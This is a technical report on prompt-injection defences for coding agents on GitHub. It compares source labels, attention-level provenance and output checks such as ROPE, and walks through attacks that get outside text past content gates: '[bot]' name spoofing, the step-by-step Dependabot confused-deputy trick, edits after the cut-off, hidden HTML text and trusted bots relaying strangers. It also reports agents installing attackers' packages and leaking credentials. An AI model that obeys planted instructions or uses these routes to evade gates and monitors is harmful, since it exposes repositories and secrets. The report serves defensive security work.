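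Without any defence, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was misled by the false claim every time. The table compares several ways of handling the claim with this model, and the last column shows how often each one changed the agent's choice between packages with honest descriptions.

| Treatment | Attacks that still worked, of 72 | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Present each description as a statement by its publisher | 72 | 6.2% |
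| The same, plus a warning that nobody has verified the descriptions | 51 | 9.3% |
| Mark the suspect sentence as unverified and forbid the agent to decide by it | 3 | 2.8% |
| Delete the suspect sentence | 0 | 2.6% |
| Delete all the descriptions | 0 | 21.0% |

Naming the speaker did not help. The agent repeated that the publisher had made the claim, then reasoned as though the claim were true. Marking the sentence itself worked much better, but when it failed, the agent mistook the note for an official warning from the registry about the honest package. A label written by the platform can therefore make a stranger's claim seem to come from the platform.

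Both single-sentence treatments need another model to find the sentence. Deleting it was less reliable on thirteen other models, where 10.3% of the successful attacks still worked. Deleting all the descriptions is closest to an author gate because it requires no judgement about the wording, but it disturbed far more honest choices than any other treatment.

Models that resist planted instructions do not seem to resist false facts equally well. Claude Opus 5 almost never obeyed the planted instructions in Guo and colleagues' tests, but with no defence it installed the attacker's package in 43 of 72 cases. GPT-5.5 never did. The package task is hard for labels because the agent could not check whether a rival package had stopped development, whereas an agent that reads a bug report can often run the code and see whether it crashes.

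*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty with monitoring for outside influence. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The number must influence the payment, although the tool has no authority to choose who gets paid. In 24 matched cases, the researchers moved a required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result and kept the action the same. Their measure of outside influence moved towards "attack" in all 24. On average, it moved further than when they changed the action to one the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory.

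They also tested AttriGuard, a published defence that repeats the agent's decision with outside text weakened and compares the results. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This kind of monitor can detect that a stranger's text affected the decision, but such text also affects the decision whenever the agent makes good use of a bug report.

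### Building the source into the model

When a label is written in words, other words in the prompt can outweigh it. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) instead has the application attach a source number to every token: 0 for the developer's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted material, and 3 for untrusted outside text. An attacker's text cannot change its number, so an attacker cannot forge a label as long as the application assigns the numbers correctly.

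The number affects the model's attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. A transformer computes a score for how strongly token *i* should draw on token *j*, then converts the scores into weights. Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends only on the two sources:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) / √*d* + *B*(source of *i*, source of *j*)

Here *q* and *k* are the vectors the model already uses to compare tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each. Training begins with *B* at −δ, a large negative value, wherever the model's output or the user's text would draw on untrusted text, and at zero elsewhere. Since the weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, this multiplies an untrusted token's weight by e^(−δ) before the model rescales the weights to sum to one, so the token's share becomes tiny but not zero.

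Four open models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters then followed fewer than 0.7% of injected instructions on every test set. When attackers could inspect the model's weights, their attacks on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters succeeded 1.4% to 1.6% of the time, compared with about 50% without the defence. Setting *B* to zero after training removed most of the protection, so the protection came mainly from the suppression.

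The design also suppresses useful facts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A newcomer's bug report with source number 3 would hardly reach the model's output. Their test of general usefulness used ordinary requests without untrusted documents, so it doesn't measure this loss. They suggest adding more levels for outside material, but that would bring back the problem of deciding which strangers deserve a higher level. For now, the design works more like a filter inside the model than a way to read strangers' content safely.

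### Checking the source outside the model

Another approach lets the agent read everything and restricts what it can do with what it read. In *ROPE* (2026), Ma, Xiao and colleagues describe a system that works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request, before any outside text arrives, and sets a rule for each sensitive input to a tool, such as the recipient of a payment. The rule might require the value to come from the request, from a sender the user named, or from the user's own records.
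2. As the agent works, ordinary code records where each piece of text came from, based on data that the platform supplies, such as a verified email address.
3. Before any tool changes something, ordinary code checks that each sensitive value appears in a source its rule allows. If it doesn't, the call fails.

No model takes part in the last check, so persuasive wording cannot influence it. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write never reaches an input restricted by source. The proof assumes that the platform's records of origin are accurate, that the list of sensitive inputs is complete, and that trusted records stay free of outside values. On AgentDyn, a demanding set of agent tasks, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time. Depending on the model, agents completed up to 84% as many tasks as they did without a defence.

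The guarantee covers only values that the system can trace. In one successful attack, the user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The article told the agent to send Alice a phishing link, and the system allowed it because the user had chosen Alice as the recipient and a message can contain any text. Much of a coding agent's output, such as patches and comments, is also free text, so the method would protect a repository less well than a bank account. The check also blocks legitimate tasks. When a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, the payment failed because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

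### What a filter can guarantee

A filter offers a guarantee that none of the trained models can match. If two threads differ only in the comments that the filter removes, the model receives exactly the same input in both cases, so those comments cannot affect what it does, however cleverly they are written or however many times someone tries. This holds for any model, including future ones. For a trained preference, we have only a success rate for the attacks that someone has tried, and that rate can change greatly with the attack. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 0.3% with a fixed text to 33.3% with an adapted one in a smaller set of similar tasks.

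The guarantee holds only if every route to the model passes through the filter, and GitHub's setup scripts show that a route can be missed. It also doesn't cover text that the filter admits.

A filter also cannot separate a stranger's facts from a stranger's instructions, so it is of little use for jobs such as triage. For those jobs, a source label and a resistant model are useful extra protection, but the firm limit has to be on the agent's actions. One of the rules in Ma and colleagues' system allows only values from a fixed list. If the triage agent's only tool applies a label from such a list, the worst an injected issue can do is make the agent apply the wrong label.

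## Can an outsider's text pass without a trusted account?

Yes, researchers have found several ways. A gate guarantees nothing about the text it admits, so an attacker tries to get hostile text treated as a trusted author's. The attacker can do this without stealing an account or slowly earning trust. Some gates have misidentified who was acting, read text that had changed since the check, or looked up permissions with the wrong person's credentials. Developers can fix all of these flaws. Better checking does not help when a trusted account repeats what a stranger wrote, because the gate has correctly identified who posted it.

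### Any name ending in "[bot]"

A GitHub App's account name ends in "[bot]". Until January 2026, the Claude Code action's check for write access approved every such name without looking up the app's permissions. But as RyotaK pointed out, anyone can register an app and install it on their own repository to get a token. With that token, the app can open an issue or pull request in any public repository, even one whose administrators never installed it.

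The action also checked that the actor was a human user, but only when someone called the agent by mentioning it. Workflows that started the agent automatically with a fixed prompt skipped this check. Anthropic ran such workflows on its own repositories, including the one that holds the action's code.

RyotaK tested an attack using an issue whose description contained a fake error message, followed by a request to try again with certain commands. The agent treated this as a failure to read the issue and ran the commands. It then copied the job's environment variables into the issue, exposing credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with write access. The same attack on the action's own repository would have let an attacker put malicious code into a component that thousands of workflows use. RyotaK tried it only in test repositories, and The Hacker News reported no public sign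 that anyone had used it on a live target.

Anthropic received the report on 12 January and fixed the flaw on 16 January by adding the human check to the automatic workflows. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* found that projects that deliberately allow all bots were still exposed, with both the Claude Code action and the Codex action. Allowing a single named app was safer, but the Claude Code action compared only the name. If a project lists an app name that nobody has registered, an attacker can register it and pass the check. Wiz calls these "dangling" apps.

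OpenAI responded by adding its option to name individual bots and by no longer trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic responded with the warning about allowed bots in its documentation, which leaves each project to avoid the problem itself. The action could instead check whether the project has installed the app, or identify the app by its permanent numeric ID, which an attacker can't claim by choosing a name.

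### Getting Dependabot to start the agent

An attacker can also get past a name check using the real Dependabot. Many projects want to process its routine updates automatically, so their workflows test whether `github.actor` is Dependabot. The field sounds as though it gives the pull request's author, but BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* explains that it gives whoever caused the latest event. An outsider can't command Dependabot in someone else's repository, but they can do so in their own fork:

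1. The attacker forks the project, adds hostile content to the fork and turns on Dependabot there.
2. Dependabot prepares an update on a new branch of the fork, which also contains the hostile content.
3. The attacker opens a pull request from that branch to the original project. The workflow starts, finds that the actor is the attacker and stops.
4. Back in the fork, the attacker comments `@dependabot recreate` on Dependabot's own pull request. Dependabot rebuilds the branch, which also updates the attacker's pull request to the original project.
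5. The update starts the workflow again. Dependabot caused this event, so the check passes.

Security people call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority gets a program with authority to act for them. Synacktiv's *GitHub Actions exploitation* first documented it for Dependabot, and BoostSecurity reports that attackers used it against the Kong Ingress Controller project in December 2024. Lupin & Holmes' *First Week, First Hack* (2026) describes the same check in the workflow of @img/colour, a package with 40 million weekly downloads. The technique doesn't depend on a language model, and people used it against ordinary automation before they tried it on agents.

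Wiz tested an attack on the Claude Code action in a project that allowed Dependabot to start the agent. The workflow rejected a run started by a researcher but accepted the next one, started by Dependabot. The agent could then read the attacker's pull request. Wiz also found several workflows with this setting in projects that had more than 1,000 stars.

Checking a numeric ID doesn't help here, because the actor really is Dependabot. BoostSecurity recommends checking who opened the pull request, which in this attack is the attacker, whatever Dependabot does afterwards. It considers this field probably safe on events other than updates to an existing pull request, and suggests using established community tools to verify Dependabot's changes. In January 2026 GitHub removed several Dependabot commands, including the merge command, but BoostSecurity does not list `recreate` among them.

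It is less clear whether the trick works on agents that start when someone comments. Wiz says that an attacker can use `@dependabot show` to make Dependabot the actor on a comment. BoostSecurity says that an outsider can't trigger this kind of event from a fork.

GitHub's integrity filter should be less exposed because it assigns levels based on an item's author, not its latest actor. A stranger's pull request would keep the stranger's level even after Dependabot updated it. A project that used both gates could misidentify who started the agent and still keep the stranger's description away from it.

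### Text that changes after the check

A gate checks a person, and the agent usually fetches the text a little later. On GitHub, authors can edit their own comments, and accounts with permission to manage issues can edit other people's. A stranger could post a harmless comment, wait for a maintainer to call the agent, and then edit it before the agent reads it.

RyotaK found a way to do something similar with a maintainer's own issue by combining two workflows. One was a triage workflow that any user could start. Its token could manage issues but not change code, which Anthropic's documentation gave as an example of an extremely limited permission. The agent published a summary of each run, so an issue with injected instructions could make it reveal the token in that summary.

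With the token, the attacker could wait for a trusted person to open an issue mentioning Claude, then edit the issue before the agent fetched it. The permission check would pass because a trusted person had created the issue. This second workflow held credentials that gave write access to the repository, so the attacker could go from opening an issue to controlling the code. The triage workflow looked limited only when considered apart from the other agents that read issues.

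The gate relied on a trusted person's issue still containing that person's words, so Anthropic added a cut-off to *Claude Code Action*. The action leaves out comments and reviews created or edited after someone triggered the agent. Anthropic extended the protection to issues and later added a test for titles that change after the trigger. It also turned off the public summaries by default.

The cut-off preserves the thread as it stood when the maintainer called the agent, which may differ from what the maintainer read. Suppose a maintainer reads a comment at 10:00 and calls the agent at 10:05. If the commenter edits the comment at 10:03, the edited version passes because it predates the cut-off. To close this gap, the maintainer would have to approve a specific version of the text.

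#### Moving the cut-off

*How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* (Jha, August 2026) showed that a collaborator without write access could move the cut-off. GitHub's triage role lets a person manage labels and comment on issues but not change code. In the affected set-up, a maintainer starts the agent by labelling an issue, and the action correctly checks that the maintainer has write access.

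The action then has to work out when the maintainer applied the label. It searched the issue's history for the latest event that added a label with that name, but did not check who had caused it. Jha's test used this sequence:

| Time | Event | Cut-off the action would use |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Maintainer applies the label and starts the agent | 10:01 |
| 10:02 | Collaborator posts a comment | 10:01 |
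| 10:03 | Collaborator removes the label and applies it again | 10:03 |

The collaborator's attempt to start the agent failed the permission check. But if the maintainer's run had not yet looked up the time, it used 10:03 and included the comment from 10:02.

The comment in the test gave a value for a release approval and contained no instruction to the agent. The maintainer's issue had asked the agent to copy the latest approval value into a file, so the agent copied the collaborator's value, committed the file and pushed it to the repository. In matching runs where the cut-off stayed at 10:01, the agent created no file. A model that ignores every injected instruction would still have failed this test, because it would have been carrying out the maintainer's request with false information.

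This gives the attacker a limited advantage. Without a content gate, the agent would have read the same comment if the collaborator had posted it at 10:00. Moving the cut-off lets the collaborator wait until the maintainer has looked over the thread, then add something the maintainer has not seen. The attack also needs a workflow that starts from a label, a collaborator willing to abuse the triage role, and good timing. GitHub's integrity filter gives anyone in the collaborator category the approved level, so it might admit this person's comment anyway.

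Anthropic validated the flaw on 13 August and rated it 7.5 out of 10. As of 24 August, Jha knew of no confirmed fix. The proposed fix is to record the event that the action authorised and use that same event to set the cut-off. If GitHub's history doesn't clearly identify the event, the run should stop. Checking that the same person applied the label would help but not be enough, since one person can apply a label twice. Until there is a fix, Jha advises projects to let only people with write access apply the label.

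#### Approvals that outlast the text

GitHub's approval labels have a similar weakness, at least in its published rules. These rules promote any issue that carries an approval label, and none of them withdraws the approval if the author later edits the issue. A newcomer could therefore submit an ordinary bug report, wait for a maintainer to approve it and then add an injection. The same applies to a comment with a maintainer's thumbs-up.

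GitHub Next says it trusts merged commits partly because they are immutable. But the merged level also covers the pull request itself, and its author can still edit the description after the merge. GitHub may handle such edits in a way its rules don't describe. If it doesn't, it could fix the problem by tying each approval to the exact text the maintainer saw and cancelling the approval when that text changes.

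Helper bots can make the same mistake with code. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* describes bots that copy changes from an outsider's fork into the main repository after a check. If the outsider changes the fork at the right moment, the bot may copy an unchecked version. The researchers first noticed this in a bot that NVIDIA used.

### A lookup with someone else's credentials

Lockdown mode is supposed to look up an author's push access with the credentials of whoever is using the server, because the result may depend on what that user is allowed to see. According to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, a version of the server that several people share over the web used the first user's credentials for everyone's lookups.

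The server created one object to perform these lookups and store the results, and connected it using the credentials of the first user who logged in. When another user logged in, the code prepared a connection with that user's credentials but discarded it because the object already existed. The object kept using the first user's connection until someone restarted the server. The developers had written it as though the server would have only one user.

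The error could make lockdown mode too strict or too permissive. If the first user's token expired, every later lookup failed and nobody could read anything that needed a check. If the first user saw a repository differently from the second, the server could classify an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the second user's agent.

pkg.go.dev's *lockdown* (2026) lists four conditions, any one of which makes content safe: a trusted bot wrote it, its author has push access, the repository is private, or the person using the server wrote it. The last condition suggests a simple example. Suppose Alice logs in first and Bob second. The server believes that Bob is Alice, so when Bob's agent reads a public issue by Alice, the server treats it as Bob's own writing. Alice's text would pass even if she had no role in the project. An attacker with an account on the shared server could try to log in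 first after each restart.

That example follows from the conditions, but nobody has demonstrated it. The test in the advisory showed only that two users received the same lookup object, and Docker Scout lists no known exploit. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 6 out of 10 and lists versions from 0.22.0 and before 1.1.2 as affected. The corrected code creates a separate lookup object for each request, with the requesting user's credentials.

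This flaw was more dangerous than the failed lookup in Classmethod's test, which only withheld an issue. The shared object could return a wrong answer without showing an error to the user or the agent.

### Trusted accounts that repeat strangers

In all of these cases the gate was wrong about who had acted, when the text had last changed, or what an author was allowed to do. Even a gate that gets all of this right can admit an outsider's words, because the person who posts a text may not have written it.

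Maintainers often quote strangers. For example, a user might email a crash log to a maintainer, who pastes it into a new issue. GitHub's filter gives the whole issue the approved level. Any injection in the log therefore reaches an agent at the default setting, although the filter would have removed the log if the user had posted it directly.

#### Release notes inside a bot's pull request

Dependabot automatically brings outsiders' text into a project. Its pull requests for security updates include release notes, changelog entries and commit details, according to GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests*. The outside package's maintainers wrote that material, and the commit details may include text from anyone whose patch they accepted. None of these people needs any connection to the project that receives the update.

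Renovate, another tool for updating packages, also copies outside text. According to the Renovate project, the tool gets the address of a package's source code from the package's registry entry, then looks at that address for release notes or a changelog. It copies the entries for the versions it is updating into the pull request's description. The package's publisher therefore controls both the text and the address Renovate fetches it from.

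GitHub's filter trusts Dependabot by default, and GitHub Next's example configuration adds Renovate to the list. A malicious release note in one of these bots' pull requests could therefore arrive at the approved level. Lockdown mode also accepts content from trusted bots. Neither GitHub nor Renovate describes such an attack, and an attacker would have to publish or influence a package that the target project uses. But the package's code could be harmless, so tests and malware scanners might not flag the update.

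A project can turn off Renovate's changelog fetching, or put a bot on the filter's blocked list. Either would remove information that an agent needs to judge an update. A package's maintainers often announce in the release notes that the new version will break existing code.

#### Agents that read strangers and write as trusted bots

According to GitHub, the account that GitHub workflows use to post comments also has the approved level. Suppose a project runs a triage agent with the minimum set to none so that it can read every new issue. The agent posts a summary of an issue under this account. A second agent, which edits code and has the minimum set to approved, can read the summary but not the issue. If the summary repeats an injection from the issue, the second agent receives the injection as trusted text.

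The triage agent gives the stranger a way to reach an agent with more permissions, even if it has almost none itself and its developers could reasonably consider it safe. The injection would have to survive the triage agent's summary, which is harder than reaching that agent directly, but an attacker could ask the triage agent to quote a particular "error message" in full.

#### Approving text without seeing or writing it

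Even a maintainer who reads an issue before approving it may miss part of it. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) showed that attackers could hide text inside an HTML picture tag. GitHub's website did not display the text, but the Copilot agent received it. The researchers surrounded the hidden text with fake warnings about encoding errors to make it less suspicious to the agent. An approval label on such an issue would also cover the hidden text.

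Developers can reduce this problem by removing text that people can't see. The Claude Code action strips HTML comments, invisible characters and some hidden attributes, according to Wiz, and GitHub's MCP server has a similar cleaning step. Showing the maintainer exactly what the model will receive would be more reliable, but the maintainer could still misjudge a visible passage or skim a long log.

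Merging has the broadest effect because it raises a stranger's text to the filter's highest level. This makes sense for code that a maintainer has reviewed. But a reviewer who accepts a stranger's correction to the README is usually checking whether it is accurate and well written, not whether an agent might read one of its sentences as an order. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in this kind of file more readily than instructions in code.

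### Tracking where each passage came from

A stronger identity check would not stop an outsider's text from getting through in the release notes. Even if GitHub required every account to use a hardware key and sign every message, the signature would only confirm that Dependabot had posted the pull request, not who wrote the release notes inside it. To let the filter check who wrote that passage, platforms, bots and agents would have to change how they handle text.

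The platform would have to label passages separately. At present the filter gives a whole comment one level. The information-flow model that underlies it has a standard way to combine material from two sources, which is to keep only the integrity tags they share:

I(comment) = I(maintainer's words) ∩ I(quoted words)

A comment that combines two people's words keeps only the tags that appear in both (∩). A maintainer's words have the tags {unapproved, approved} and a stranger's have none, so the combined comment has none and drops to the lowest ordinary level. This is safe, but it would hide a maintainer's reply whenever it quoted a stranger. To remove only the quotation, the filter would have to identify where it began and ended.

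Bots could easily label the outside text they include. Renovate, for example, fetches the release notes in its pull requests from a known source, so it could mark them as outside text. GitHub would then need a rule for people who are trusted in one project and unknown in another. The lead maintainer of a popular package may deserve some trust from the projects that use it, but GitHub's author categories describe a person's relationship to a single repository.

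Text that people copy from an email or chat is harder to trace because it arrives without a record of its author. GitHub could recognise its own quotation formatting and search for passages that match earlier comments. These checks would miss paraphrases, screenshots and anything a maintainer copied from another site. GitHub could also ask maintainers to mark outside material, but a busy maintainer would sometimes forget.

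When an agent summarises ten comments, nobody can say reliably which comment influenced which word. The cautious rule is to give the summary the lowest trust level of anything the agent read. One stranger's comment would then lower the level of the agent's entire output, and of the output of any agent that later read it. A project that used agents heavily would soon have very little text above the lowest level, and maintainers would have to approve items by hand to make them usable again.

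GitHub has already built part of what this would need. Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes a record of which workflow and run created each item on the site, and gives every run an integrity level based on its filter settings. It also keeps agents' saved memory in a separate branch for each level. With these records, the filter could give the triage agent's summary the level of the run that produced it, instead of trusting the account that posted it. This would stop a low-integrity agent from passing a stranger's text to a more powerful one. It would not help with a crash log pasted by a maintainer, because no workflow created it.

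Ma and colleagues' ROPE system tracks individual values more closely, but it would accept a stranger's account number as legitimate if a maintainer pasted it into a trusted record.

### Which of these failures better code can fix

One way to tell a bug from a limit is to ask whether the failure would still happen if the gate always had the right record of which account posted a text, what that account may do and whether the text has changed since. Such a gate would stop the stranger's app, the pull request that Dependabot updated and the edited issue. It would also ignore the collaborator's second label and look up permissions as the right user. These failures are therefore bugs, even though some took several attempts to fix and Jha's had no confirmed fix in August. Hidden text is mostly a bug too, because developers can make sure the maintainer and the model get the same text.

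The same gate would admit the pasted crash log, the release notes and the merged README, because trusted accounts posted or approved them. Origin tracking could catch many of the passages that bots and agents copy, but it would also hide more of the useful text. The project depends on maintainers to notice outsiders' text that people copy, and on the agent having too little power to do much damage when they miss it.

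## What happens when a trusted account is taken over?

A gate can identify an account correctly without detecting that someone else has taken it over. GitHub Next concedes that its filter would keep approving comments from a maintainer's hijacked account. GitHub relies on other limits, such as a firewall around the agent, to contain the damage.

How much an account takeover matters depends on what the thief could have done without an agent, which is usually a lot. Two large thefts of maintainer accounts on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, illustrate this.

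### chalk and debug, September 2025

Josh Junon maintained chalk and debug, two small packages that a very large number of programs use. On 8 September 2025, Junon received an email from npmjs.help, a domain that attackers had registered three days earlier. The email said that npm users had to renew their two-factor authentication, the proof of identity that a site requires besides a password. Junon followed the link in the email. According to Upwind, the fake site collected the username, the password and a live one-time code, which was enough to take over the account. Koi reports that Junon then could not log back in and that password reset emails never arrived.

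Breached.company puts the email at 13:00 UTC and the first malicious release at 13:16. The security company Aikido detected the releases at 13:21 and warned the public at 14:16, and Junon confirmed the theft at 15:15. Krebs on Security (2025) reports at least 18 affected packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The added code was narrowly designed to steal cryptocurrency, so the attack did much less harm than it could have.

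Junon said in a message, reproduced in fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, that only the npm account was affected. The attacker could publish packages as Junon but could not comment on GitHub as Junon, so an agent that trusted Junon's GitHub comments was not exposed.

### keyv, August 2026

The second theft did include a GitHub account. Antipov (2026), in *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код*, calls it 2026's largest attack on open-source code. The victim was Jared Wray, who maintains keyv, a data-storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads.

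Cycode reconstructed the attack from public records. At 09:02 UTC on 4 August, the attacker used Wray's account to push a malicious commit directly to keyv's main branch. The malicious version reached npm at 09:35, and malicious versions of ten of Wray's other packages followed within an hour. The project's own workflow built most of these releases from code that was already malicious, so they carried valid provenance, a signed record of where a package was built.

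Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports an automatic alert at "5:39 AM EST". If the company meant daylight time, that was 09:39 UTC, four minutes after the release. Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got in, though Microsoft says the evidence points to stolen credentials.

*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the packages' combined downloads, not the number of infections. Cycode points out that the malicious keyv release was a new major version, which most projects' update rules would not have accepted automatically, although routine updates did install some of the smaller packages. Unit 42, a security research team, detected the malware running in 10 organisations' or users' environments, but it can see only part of the internet, so the true number is very uncertain.

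### From one account to the next

The keyv releases carried ChainDrop, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, which first appeared in September 2025. The worm runs when a developer installs an infected package. It searches the computer for access tokens and uses any suitable npm token to add itself to every package that the token's owner can publish. It then spreads to other developers who install those packages. Elastic Security Labs found that, to spread this way, the worm needs a token that can publish without two-factor authentication.

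StepSecurity counted 444 infected packages between 09:40 and 13:20 UTC. The worm had republished 433 of them, and the other 11 came from the original theft. Antipov reports that Shai-Hulud's full source code had been public since 12 May, so the next attacker doesn't have to write a worm.

The worm also spreads through repositories. With a suitable GitHub token, it adds settings files that run the malware when someone opens the project in the VS Code editor or starts a Claude Code session. Unit 42 found that the Claude Code route pointed to a missing file in its sample, so only the VS Code route worked. A content gate would not have stopped either route, because the editor or agent program runs the settings file itself, without the model having to read it.

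### What does the agent add?

A thief with write access can change the code directly, as the keyv attacker did, without needing an agent to obey a comment, and can usually get the repository's secrets too. According to Unit 42, ChainDrop gets them by adding a workflow that collects them into a downloadable file. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an attacker used stolen accounts to run a secret-stealing program in at least 1,806 repositories.

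An agent adds more to what a thief can do with a stolen account when the gate treats the account as more trusted than its repository permissions would suggest. GitHub's filter treats organisation members as trusted even if they lack write access to the repository. A thief with one of those accounts cannot push code or add a workflow there, but can leave a comment and wait for a maintainer to call a code-writing agent into the thread.

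| What the thief wants | With the account alone | With an agent's help |
|---|---|---|
| To change code | Possible with write access, unless the branch is protected | Possible without write access, if the agent has it |
| To read secrets | Usually possible with write access | May include secrets reserved for the agent's job |
| To get past review | Needs a second person's approval | May be able to approve the agent's work |
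| To reach other repositories | Limited to those the account can open | Extends to those the agent's token can open |
| To work fast | A script can attack hundreds of packages in hours | Little gain |

Projects often require someone other than the author to approve a change. If the agent opens pull requests under its own name, a thief can use a stolen account to ask it for a malicious change and then approve that change from the same account. A project can prevent this by barring whoever started the agent from approving its work.

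In a big organisation, an attacker may gain the most from access to other repositories. GitHub's filter lets an agent read every repository its token can access, unless the filter's owner narrows it. If that token covers the whole organisation, a member of one small project could use the agent to extract another project's private code, much as Levi did from a public issue.

An attack through an agent can also continue after the owner recovers the account. Suppose Wray's thief had left instructions in twenty old issues. Even if Wray had recovered the account the next day, the comments would still have been there, under a trusted name, when a maintainer asked an agent to go through the backlog in October. The agent's actions would also appear under its own name. The attackers behind ChainDrop already exploit that confusion by signing the worm's commits "claude", which Cycode warns could send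 investigators after an AI agent instead of the hijacked account.

### The chance that someone steals at least one account

Let *q* be the chance that an attacker takes over a particular trusted account during a year. The account stays safe with probability 1 − *q*. If thefts are independent, all *n* accounts stay safe with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

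| Trusted accounts | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% |

These values of *q* are only illustrative, and the true rate surely differs between a maintainer with a hardware key and one who reuses passwords. Still, the table shows how quickly small individual risks add up. If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, a project that wants to keep the yearly chance of any theft below 10% can trust at most ten accounts.

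Real thefts are not independent. A phishing campaign can send many maintainers the same email in the same week, and a worm uses each stolen token to look for more. For a given average *q*, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one theft in a year, because the thefts fall in fewer years. Suppose *q* is 0.5% in nine years out of ten and 5.5% in the tenth, during a large campaign. The average is still 1%, but the yearly chance of at least one theft among 200 accounts falls from 86.6% to about 67%.

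When account thefts cluster, a year with no thefts is more likely, but so is a disastrous one. In the bad year, the organisation should expect to lose about eleven accounts. This is a problem for any defence that relies on one trusted person to catch what another person's stolen account does.

#### Dormant collaborators and large organisations

An inactive collaborator adds as much to *n* as an active one, and perhaps more to the risk, since someone who has moved on may not notice a strange login. On 17 June 2026, a single npm account republished 144 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, in 88 minutes. Voss writes in *The Package That Reads Your Keys* that the account belonged to a contributor who had been given publishing rights long before and still had them. A project loses almost nothing when it stops trusting a dormant account, because the account gives an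 agent nothing useful to read.

Trusting every member of an organisation is riskier when the organisation is large. Suppose an organisation has 200 members, eight of whom maintain a particular repository, and each account has the illustrative 1% yearly chance (*q*) of being stolen. A gate that admits only the maintainers has a 7.7% chance of admitting at least one stolen account in a year, compared with 86.6% for a gate that admits every member. GitHub's filter admits every member, and none of its documented settings lowers the trust given to ordinary members as a group. The Claude Code action has an optional list of permitted commenters, which could name only the eight maintainers. They can already change the code, so a thief who takes over one of their accounts gains less from having its comments trusted too.

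### Which defences would have worked?

Four of the five usual defences can work before any harm occurs. The fifth, a central block list, can't help until someone discovers that the account has been stolen.

| Defence | When it acts | chalk and debug | keyv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Before harm | Would have stopped the theft | Unclear, since the entry point is unknown |
| Suspending trust after a credential change | Before harm, if the thief changes something | Could have delayed the releases | No reported change to react to |
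| A second approver | Before harm | Only if npm had required one for releases | Could have stopped the first push |
| Removing inactive members | Before harm | No effect, because Junon was active | No effect, because Wray was active |
| A central block list | After discovery | Too late for the first releases | Too late for the first releases |

#### Phishing-resistant login

A security key or passkey ties its response to the address of the site that requests it. Junon's key would have produced a response for npmjs.help, which the attackers could not have used on the real site. A one-time code isn't tied to an address, so a fake site can collect it and pass it on within seconds.

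Stronger login does less to prevent theft from a computer where the owner is already logged in. In March 2026 attackers took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular library for making web requests. Openwall (2026) quotes the maintainer as saying that the attackers used deception to install remote-control malware on the maintainer's PC. VentureBeat notes that npm had already introduced mandatory security-key authentication and short-lived publishing tokens, but a stolen long-lived token still worked. GitHub reports in *Investigation update* (2026) that a poisoned VS Code extension compromised a GitHub employee's device in May and that the attacker copied internal repositories.

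#### Suspending trust after a credential change

Attackers often change an account's details to lock the owner out. Junon lost access right after the fake update, and Endor Labs found that the axios attacker had replaced the maintainer's email address. A gate could stop trusting an account for a day or two after any such change, giving the owner time to report the takeover.

A thief who knows the rule can avoid triggering it by leaving the account details unchanged, and a thief with a stolen token has no need to change them. The rule also blocks honest maintainers whenever they replace a password or a lost phone. Projects can't normally see these changes, so GitHub would have to report them, and its filter has no documented setting for this. The rule still seems worth having as a low-burden extra check on agents with powerful permissions, where a two-day wait rarely matters.

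#### A second approver

Requiring a second person to approve each change would have blocked the push to keyv's main branch if Wray's account could not turn the requirement off, though administrator accounts often can. The rule also has to cover every way of publishing code. According to Datadog Security Labs, the axios attacker bypassed the project's release process by publishing directly from the stolen account, and Microsoft found that many of ChainDrop's releases had no matching change in any repository.

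For an agent, the equivalent is a second person who approves its work before it takes effect. The benefit shrinks as the trusted group grows. With *q* at 1% and independent thefts, the chance of two or more thefts in a year is 0.3% among 8 accounts but 59.5% among 200. These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because the same attacker must hold both accounts at once, but a worm can make that happen. The second approver should therefore come from a short list rather than the whole organisation.

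#### Removing inactive members

This defence reduces *n*. If an organisation of 200 finds that only 50 people still take part, removing the other 150 cuts the illustrative yearly risk from 86.6% to 39.5%. If Voss's account is right, it would have prevented the Mastra attack. The drawback is an occasional request from somebody who wants to return. It also doesn't protect the active maintainers, whose accounts attackers may value most.

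#### A central block list

Once a team knows an account has been stolen, adding it once to GitHub's shared block list hides its issues and comments from agents in every workflow the list covers. This hides anything the thief planted earlier, but also the owner's genuine comments. The team still has to check the setup scripts, which don't use the list, and remove any malicious files from the code.

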